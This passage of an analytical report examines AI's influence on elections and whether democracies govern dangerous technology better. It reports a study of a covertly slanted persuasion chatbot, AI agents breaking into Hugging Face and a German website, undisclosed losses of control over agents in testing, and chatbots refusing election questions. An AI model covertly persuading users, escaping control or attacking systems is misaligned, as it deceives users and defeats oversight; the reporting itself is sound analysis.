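The chatbot that was covertly trying to persuade people about basic income seldom had an opening to raise it, even though the researchers had picked a subject that touches on work and money and, halfway through, added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When the subject did come up, the chatbot spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits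 gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

Timing explains part of the gap between 1 point and 21, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. But it can't explain most of the gap, because even among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden arguments' effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

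Participants with the slanted chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company can persuade strongly or secretly, but will struggle to do both by changing a chatbot's instructions. They add that outsiders could detect a slanted chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions. This lends some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release, since a test of what a model can do in conversation would have shown only the 21 points.

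A determined company could train the slant into the model, which the experiment did not test and which might persuade better than an instruction. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a prominent election.

### Between an experiment and a ballot

None of these researchers measured votes. An AI's argument can affect a vote only if it reaches the voter, holds their attention, and remains convincing until election day despite the other side's reply.

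Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change when people have no choice about hearing the message. Outside a laboratory, people mostly ask chatbots about things other than politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, during the midterm campaign. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Other data show more interest in politics generally. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), the political scientist Jonathan Nagler says political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. But only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot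 for information about the 2026 election.

Campaigns also have trouble getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues could count on 14 minutes of attention because they were paying their participants. A campaign that texts a parent at dinner time will usually get no reply. The people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot tend to follow politics closely, and their views are the hardest to change.

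Participants heard only one side in each of these conversations, but a voter in an election may hear from the other side the next day. If both parties have equally good AI, much of the effect should cancel out. It won't cancel out if one party can afford a better model, or if the company supplying both parties decides which positions its AI will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the second possibility, which is more troubling for democracy because equal access would not prevent it.

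Persuasion also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign can reduce this problem by holding its conversations in the final week, but every other campaign will be talking to the same voters then.

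### Small effects in close races

Even a one-point shift in support can decide an election. In a hypothetical race with a million voters, candidate A leads candidate B by 50.4% to 49.6%, or 8,000 votes. Half of the voters use a chatbot whose maker secretly favours B, and it raises B's support among them by one percentage point. If those 5,000 votes all come from A, the margin shifts by 10,000 and B wins by 2,000.

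As a general rule:

*largest lead that AI can overturn = 2 × share of voters reached × net shift among them*

| Voters reached | Net shift among them | Largest lead overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 8% | 1 point | 0.16 points |
| 8% | 21 points | 3.4 points |
| 8% | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |

The 8% is Pew's figure for the share of people who used chatbots for election information. In the third row, each of them has an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot just before voting, and every chatbot favours the same candidate. In the fourth row, the same conversations took place months earlier, and their effect on opinion has faded about as much as it did in the British experiments. In the last row, both sides use equally persuasive AI.

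George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. The effect in any row of the table but the last would have been enough to overturn that margin. AI could tip a very close race, but so could many other things, such as bad weather or the confusing ballot paper in Palm Beach County that probably lost Al Gore the state.

A slanted chatbot would push every race in the same direction, unlike the weather. A party with 202 of a parliament's 400 seats loses its majority if three of its narrowest wins go the other way, and a national chatbot could affect all three without anyone targeting them. This effect on close races is a better reason for concern than the average effect alone. The concern applies mainly to the few companies with very many users, and the Velez experiment suggests they would have trouble hiding such an effort.

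### Fake voices and AI-made advertisements

The robocalls in New Hampshire in January 2024 show how hard it is to measure damage even after investigators have found who was responsible. Biden was not on the primary ballot but won easily as a write-in candidate. Nobody knows how many recipients stayed at home because of the fake call. The federal communications regulator fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, and a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

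AI's effect on elections abroad is just as hard to determine. Shortly before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party came second, about five points behind. To decide the result on its own, the recording would have had to switch about 2.5% of all voters from Progressive Slovakia to the winning party, which would be a large effect for one clip. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, in which more than nine million people had voted, after intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The files dealt mainly with networks of accounts and paid promotion, neither of which requires AI. Romanians still argue about whether the evidence justified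 the annulment.

By the 2026 US midterms, campaigns used AI openly and often. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The increase is so large partly because hardly anyone bought such ads before, with only $50,000 spent in 2024 (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

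These totals count ads that use AI, whether or not they deceive anyone. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, counts ads that carry an AI label, ads that journalists or a commercial tracker have identified, and ads that its own staff have spotted and confirmed (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). It includes ads that AI has merely enhanced. The project considers its total an underestimate, since AI can be hard to detect. But many of the ads it finds are jokes that would fool nobody. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that show Spencer Pratt, who ran unsuccessfully for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who lost the race for governor of California, as a gladiator.

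Other ads attribute fabricated statements to real opponents. PolitiFact examined several by a group called Citizens for Sanity, in which a lifelike, AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" in a scene that never took place. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no label disclosing the use of AI. No federal law requires such a label, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the lack of labels on the patchwork of state laws.

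Talarico answered with his own ad, in which he walks among television sets showing the attacks and denies them one by one. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." Opposing campaigns can blunt a fake this way if they have the money and there is still time before the vote. Voters may also dislike AI-made ads. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that consumers tended to prefer ads made by people, although the ads consumers prefer may not be the ones that change votes.

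Republicans lost both houses of Congress, but this is poor evidence that their AI ads failed. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and without the ads it might have lost more. To measure the ads' effect, someone would have to show some voters an AI ad and others the same message filmed with actors, then find out how each group voted. That experiment would still miss the effect of lower production costs, which let a campaign make far more ads and keep the ones that work.

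Studies of persuasion would also miss AI's effects on trust. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' fear that voters will begin to doubt real recordings as well as fake ones. A politician recorded taking a bribe could then claim that the recording was made with AI. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that studies elections, told Hendrix (2026) for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it connected with AI. Studies of persuasion would not count officials who resign because of these threats.

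Foreign governments have used AI too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated news stories, credited them to seven made-up reporters, and tried to place them in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). This shows that the stories fooled editors, but not that they changed readers' minds.

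### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot can keep someone from voting by giving them the wrong deadline, even if it doesn't try to persuade them. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who asked AI models when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. About 92% to 95% of the answers were right. They were consistently less accurate when Greene asked in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

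Some models refused to answer election questions, which doesn't mislead voters but means they have to look elsewhere for an answer. The language of the question also affected whether Google showed an AI-written overview.

If all of the 8% of adults in Pew's survey had asked one question about how to vote, and 5% to 8% of the answers were wrong, between 0.4% and 0.64% of adults would have received bad information. These are upper estimates, because many people asked about something else, and a wrong answer about a polling station's opening hours often does no harm. The errors might still matter in a close race if they fell mostly on one side, which could happen if they were more common in Spanish but not if they were random.

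This is also the easiest problem to fix, because officials publish the correct answers and a developer can test its model against them before every election. According to Bode and Groome, one obstacle is that AI companies and election officials barely talk to each other.

### Whether AI helps voters check politicians

The fake Biden call implied that voting in a primary uses up a vote needed in November. Anyone who asked a good chatbot today whether that is true would probably learn within seconds that it isn't. The optimistic case is that AI lets every voter find out how a senator voted on a bill, or compare a manifesto with the budget that followed it. Until now, mostly journalists and lobbyists have had the time for such work.

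Bode and Groome report that people ask chatbots for facts about politics much more often than for advice on whom to support. Ahmed reports that chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories in the Brennan Center's tests. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That effect is larger than the one open conversation had on views about basic income in their own study. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile towards the other side, when they thought the message came from AI rather than a person.

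The same abilities are useful for deception. If people listen more openly to a chatbot because they think it is neutral, a company or party that biases it will benefit. Chatbots also have gaps as research tools for voters. Most of those the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. A voter could therefore get a good answer about whether voting machines are rigged but a useless one about whether a video of Talarico is real.

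Correct answers from a chatbot also improve accountability only if voters ask the questions and then vote differently because of what they learn. The persuasion experiments give reason to doubt the second step, because facts from a chatbot face the same competition from other messages as propaganda does and are forgotten as easily. For now, the optimistic case is about as well supported as the alarming one. In both, AI performs impressively in conversation, but nobody has shown that this changes how people vote.

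### What elections can tell us about coups

Nearly all of this evidence concerns influence on voters, the first of the three families of threat, and has very little bearing on the risk of a seizure of power. An AI-enabled coup would be just as dangerous if chatbots had never changed a vote. The Ugandan police, for example, did not use their cameras to persuade anyone. Somebody can therefore think that fears about deepfakes were exaggerated and still take AI-enabled coups seriously. Similarly, evidence that AI can out-argue a debating champion does not show that an army of robots would obey a president's illegal order.

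The link with entrenchment is closer. Persuasion was weak in the Velez experiment and in open campaigns partly because, in free societies, users who dislike a slanted chatbot can switch to another, a candidate can answer a false advertisement on television the same week, and outside researchers can publish an audit without going to prison. A government that licensed only one chatbot, put it into every school and benefits office, and banned the opposition's advertising would remove most of these obstacles to persuasion.

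It might still fail to persuade people. In the American experiment, people who received more of the hidden arguments were no more persuaded than those who received fewer, and citizens of dictatorships have long practice in ignoring official opinions. But the Americans could read any newspaper they liked between conversations, and people who can't may be less resistant.

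## Whether democracies manage dangerous technology better

The dependence argument holds only if democracies manage dangerous technology better than other governments. No government has yet faced an AI catastrophe, so the evidence comes from older dangers and the first few years of AI regulation.

### Famines, earthquakes and epidemics

The best-known argument of this kind is the economist Amartya Sen's claim, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Famines seldom threaten more than a tenth of a population, and a government can usually prevent one by giving people paid work so that they can buy food. But it has to know about the danger and want to act. In a democracy, newspapers report the danger, and elections and opposition parties give the government a reason to respond. In China between 1958 and 1961, local officials reported enormous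 harvests that didn't exist, no newspaper could contradict them, and about 30 million people died. India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947 but no comparable famine.

Critics point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Whether these cases count against Sen's claim depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy has to function. Sen's own work shows a more serious limit. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's everyday death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of the Chinese famine every eight years or so. Everyday deaths get little press coverage, and Indian governments could stay in power despite them. If AI follows this pattern, democracies will respond well to a system that shuts down a hospital but badly to gradual disempowerment.

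Research on natural disasters also favours democracies, with similar qualifications. Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found fewer deaths in democracies. Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011) found that, among autocracies, earthquakes killed more people where ruling parties were poorly organised and, among democracies, where governments were corrupt.

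Elections also give governments too little reason to prepare for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage. This is discouraging for AI because no relief effort could follow a permanent loss of control, so everything would depend on preparation.

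The evidence from epidemics is the most mixed. In 2003 the Chinese authorities concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in Beijing until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to journalists. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded another doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. Yet once China's government acknowledged the outbreak, it kept deaths very low for almost two years, while the United States had one of the worst records of any rich country.

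Many democracies recorded more deaths per head than autocracies did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but they also differed in how accurately they recorded deaths. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021) compared official COVID-19 deaths with the rise in deaths from all causes. Many countries had counted accurately, but Russia, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan had reported only a fraction of the deaths, and Tajikistan had reported about one in a hundred.

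### Reactors, germs and bombs

Nuclear accidents are a closer parallel to AI. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began at about four in the morning, and a local radio station reported it before nine. The operating company played down the accident, but reporters and state officials didn't have to rely on the company for information. A presidential commission published a critical report within seven months. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. It didn't tell the world until 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation.

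Before the accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union looked more alike. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, much as one later did at Three Mile Island. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other operators, but the warning never reached them. In 1983 Soviet engineers in Lithuania noticed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Chernobyl's operators didn't know this. The contrast between the two countries is therefore much better evidence that democracies disclose more after an accident than that they are better at preventing one.

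Democracies have also hidden accidents. On 29 September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak in the Soviet Union, and eleven days later a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. The British government admitted the fire and had farmers pour away contaminated milk, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full inquiry report, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States. The report came out in 1988. The Soviet government didn't acknowledge the Mayak explosion until 1989. The British public was therefore told far more than the Soviet public, though still much less than the British government knew.

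The difference is even smaller for weapons. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Officials told the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. A secret review in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one, but Americans learned of this only in 2013, when the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the document.

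The worst case under autocracy is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded the programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and no Russian leader admitted the truth until 1992. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, although the US Army had earlier sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco without telling residents.

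A democracy probably could not have hidden such a large and illegal programme for so long. But where a democratic government can classify a subject as secret, courts, reporters and voters have little information to act on.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

Democracies are richer than autocracies on average, and wealth could produce much of the pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that an earthquake kills 10 people in a rich country and 100 in a poor one, regardless of the form of government. If 80% of democracies are rich but only 20% of autocracies are, the average earthquake kills 28 people in a democracy and 82 in an autocracy. Democracies would look nearly three times safer even though their form of government had no effect on the number of deaths.

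Democracies still did better after Kahn adjusted for income, but that adjustment may hide part of democracy's effect. Acemoglu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run. If democracy makes a country richer and that wealth saves lives, adjusting for income leaves out some of the lives democracy saves.

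State capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out what it decides, is even harder to separate from democracy. A country with honest building inspectors will probably also have honest election officials. That safer countries hold elections doesn't show whether the elections, the inspectors or an older habit of public honesty made them safer. Concealment biases the figures in the other direction, because a government that hides deaths looks better than it is.

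Researchers can compare many famines and earthquakes but only a handful of major accidents with new technology, and a few of the best-known happened in a single dictatorship, the Soviet Union. Chernobyl and Three Mile Island differed in their reactors as well as their governments, since Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment building. With a free press but the same reactor, the Soviet government might have told people about the accident sooner but still have lost the reactor.

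The record supports a moderate belief that open societies discover their mistakes sooner. It gives much less reason to think that they make fewer.

### Three bills and no law

In the United States, the legislature has been the slowest institution to act on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. The Senate was on its August recess until 14 September, while news accumulated of AI models breaking into other organisations' systems (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

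By December there were more substantive proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for testing advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
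| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can limit how fast capabilities grow, and makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others |

None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with backers from both parties, though so far only one of its backers is a Republican. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

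Passing a bill would not be enough either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for regulation, points out that a pre-release check works only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The outcome again depends on state capacity, since an elected legislature can quickly create an agency without giving it the means to do its job.

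The executive has moved faster. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Emergency action outside normal lawmaking carries the dangers that critics of safety measures describe. It is also weak evidence for the dependence argument, because autocracies are good at issuing orders quickly.

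### The companies' part in the rules

Some of the pressure for a law comes from the companies it would regulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development generally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act is six to nine times as long.

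Leading companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. But VandeHei and Allen wrote that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of tests and audits, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. The term usually means that an industry comes to control its own regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects for a different reason. He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and wants regulation, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

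Whether Sacks's charge holds depends on which companies a law covers. One earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, defines a frontier developer as a company with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it could also exempt a small company that released a dangerous model for anyone to download, a risk safety advocates have long pointed out.

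Karpf's worry is harder to address by drafting. Japan is a long-established democracy, and after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a commission appointed by its parliament blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Elections had not prevented the collusion, but a public body was able to investigate it and publish its conclusion, which is roughly the advantage the older cases suggest.

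### A lawsuit and a news story

The most useful American evidence so far comes from outside Congress. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a "public nuisance". The suit asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

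Lawsuits can make public what companies have not disclosed. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, could learn about an American company's accidents from an American court filing. Bonta's office had announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on the 30th.

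No court has ruled on this yet. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The financial penalties could be small. The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The suit also asks for court orders and any profits from the alleged violations, which matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size.

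In September, Reuters revealed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into a German website in May and used it as a message board. Company officials had learned of it weeks before the report and "kept it under wraps", in Reuters' words as Irwin quotes them.

Voters have had less effect so far, but that may change. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC. In November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll which found that AI and data centres were a major consideration for more than half of voters. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chips and surveillance, and Senator Ed Markey wrote that there would be a great many subpoenas. Subpoenas can uncover facts, but they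 don't limit what anyone may build.

### Other democracies, and China

Being a democracy doesn't predict what a government will do about AI. Kalniņa and Noyes's *Guarding Democracy in the Age of AI* compares several democracies. The European Union has a binding law centred on fundamental rights, which critics call too complex. Canada's proposed AI law failed to pass. Japan adopted an act to promote AI in 2025 and moved away from stricter guidelines. Australia relies on voluntary principles. In the United States, policy has changed with the president, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI. California passed one anyway. A system that divides power acts slowly, but it also keeps a single unconcerned administration from stopping all regulation.

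China regulated generative AI earlier than most democracies did. Since August 2023 it has required companies whose public AI services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, which is the kind of measurable requirement American safety advocates would like for other dangers.

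But the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The rest mainly covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. These rules show that a one-party state can write detailed requirements for AI and make companies follow them, and that it will use them to protect itself. Such a state might apply the same methods to loss of control if it became frightened enough, and the dependence argument doesn't rule that out.

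Comparing the safety records of the United States and China is much harder. The United States has a long public list of AI incidents, partly because its companies publish reports and partly because reporters and prosecutors find what the companies leave out. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its agents 80 times, the government could demand the number and then keep it secret. A short list of known accidents in China would therefore be weak evidence of safety, just as Tajikistan's low count of COVID-19 deaths was weak evidence that few people had died.

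### How wanting democracies to win can speed the race

Amodei wants to slow down AI development but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Many people who value democracy would agree with both, but the two aims conflict when slowing down might let an authoritarian state do so first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) examines this conflict with a mathematical model of teams that can gain speed by cutting back on safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and it can also grow when teams know more about each other's progress.

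A simplified version with invented figures shows why enmity matters. Two countries are trying to build superintelligence. A careful project has a 5% chance of ending in disaster for everyone, and a rushed one has a 20% chance. If both are careful, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. Score a safe victory as 100 and disaster as 0. A safe victory by the rival falls somewhere in between, depending on how bad one thinks it would be. The table gives the average result for a country whose rival is being careful:

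| How bad the rival's victory would be | Result if careful | Result if rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% as bad as disaster | 86 | 79 |
| 50% as bad | 71 | 74 |
| As bad as disaster | 48 | 64 |

Rushing becomes the better choice once a country sees its rival's victory as more than about 42% as bad as disaster. The rival can reason the same way. If both rush, they are still equally likely to win, but the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. Even a country that thinks its rival's victory is as bad as disaster then averages 40 instead of 48.

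The direct-harm argument can therefore make the race more dangerous, because it persuades people that a lasting autocracy would be a catastrophe, which moves them down the table. The argument may still be true, but anyone who uses it against a foreign government should also want a way for both sides to slow down together.

A country with a large lead can be careful without falling behind, so export controls on chips might give it more time for safety. Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This works only if the leading country uses the time for safety. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, which is a small start, but a company with American rivals a few months behind can't use much of the country's lead over China on its own. Each tightening of controls also gives China a reason to see talk of safety as another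 weapon.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Democratic leaders do not always sound more cautious about AI than authoritarian ones. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Leaders may not act on what they say, and by human control Xi may have meant control by the party. Still, the episode is evidence against the simple view that democracies are reliably more cautious, since their leaders would then presumably be the ones asking for caution.

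The United States and China have agreed on a few points. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September they decided to set up a channel for AI safety and to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

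Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour, or that someone approves 200 targets a day by pressing a button. Without a text, neither government can accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and courts, legislators and reporters in both countries cannot check their own government's conduct against it.

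History gives some reason to hope that dictatorships can cooperate with democracies to reduce shared dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and eliminated a class of missiles under a 1987 treaty. The Soviet Union also proposed the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and both governments supported it. The Soviet Union did all of this without holding free elections. The 1987 treaty let each side inspect the other's bases. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet government violated it on an enormous scale. Inspection seems to have mattered more than trust, although software is harder to inspect than missiles.

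### Whether to mention democracy in a safety treaty

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2023), a British public body that supports democracy abroad, urged leaders to discuss "the safety of democratic systems" at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It also wanted democracies to coordinate their approach and set an example against repressive uses of AI. China attended the summit and signed its declaration.

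A government that doesn't hold competitive elections is unlikely to sign a treaty that treats their absence as a safety failure. Requiring every agreement on superintelligence to cover elections too might therefore prevent agreement on either. The dependence argument makes agreement even less likely if people take it to mean that no autocracy can be a reliable partner, because they will then see little point in negotiating.

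Separate agreements avoid most of the problem. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, already has a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Kalniņa and Noyes find its list of signatories promising but worry about how much room it leaves each country to interpret it. Democracies could strengthen that convention among themselves while they negotiate with China about tests, incident reports and the control of weapons. Some human-rights advocates will dislike the negotiations with China, since an agreement can make a repressive government look respectable, as was true of every arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

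### Taiwan's assembly and the 94% figure

Democracies can act quickly. In Taiwan, an assembly of 447 citizens met in March 2024 to discuss impersonation advertisements, and parliament passed the anti-fraud law about four months later. The EU, by comparison, took three years to turn a proposal into its AI Act, and had to rewrite part of it when generative AI arrived.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who report the 94% fall in these advertisements, aren't outside evaluators, because one of them, Audrey Tang, was Taiwan's digital minister when the ministry held the assembly. There is no comparison with a similar country that lacked the law, and platforms might have removed many of the advertisements anyway. The figure also covers only one type of fraud, so a swindler who moved from Facebook advertisements to private messages would add to the fall.

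A large fall is plausible, because the law made platforms verify who pays for advertisements and let the government fine them. Taiwan fined Meta, Facebook's owner, under the law in 2025. But if fines caused the fall, an autocracy could have achieved the same result without consulting anyone. The assembly plausibly added speed and consent. Legislators from rival parties could support strong measures against powerful companies because a cross-section of the public had already done so, and it was hard to call the law government censorship.

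Research on other assemblies makes this believable. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that people who deliberate together learn more about the issue, develop more considered views and become more willing to accept decisions they dislike. They also describe how partisans who expect their opponents to break democratic rules are tempted to break them first, a trap that resembles the AI race. Correcting exaggerated beliefs about the other side increases support for the rules.

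The main obstacle to using citizens' assemblies more widely is their size. They usually have 50 to 200 members because they need trained facilitators, a venue and money to pay participants. Taiwan's online rooms held about ten people each. Enríquez and colleagues think AI could extend deliberation to tens of thousands of people by prompting them to reflect, grouping and summarising their contributions, and keeping discussions civil. Each extra participant would then require more computing time rather than more of a facilitator's time. They warn that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views. They also warn that deliberation is inherently slow, so AI should make information easier to find without rushing people's thinking.

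An assembly is best suited to questions of value, such as how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for faster medical research, but it can't find out whether a model is hiding its goals.

### Which institutions carry the benefit

Of the democratic institutions that help manage danger, a free press has the strongest record. Sen credits it, along with elections, with preventing famine. Journalists told Pennsylvanians about the accident at Three Mile Island within hours, and they revealed an AI incident that a company had kept quiet. Reporters depend on sources, so legal protection for employees who talk to them may matter as much as protection for the reporters themselves.

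Courts and independent prosecutors can force a company to hand over information that a reporter could only ask for, as California did with OpenAI. They usually act after the harm, which is a serious weakness if the first big failure is irreversible. They help AI safety mainly by responding to the smaller failures that come before it, provided someone learns from them.

Elections help less directly, by giving leaders a reason to care about what the press and courts uncover. Without that reason, exposure might change nothing. But voters reward disaster relief more than preparation, and elections are infrequent.

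Expert agencies handle most day-to-day prevention, but they are the least distinctively democratic of the four, since China has them too. In a democracy, outsiders can also expose an agency that fails or gets too close to the industry it regulates. Japan's parliamentary commission did this, but only after three reactors had melted down.

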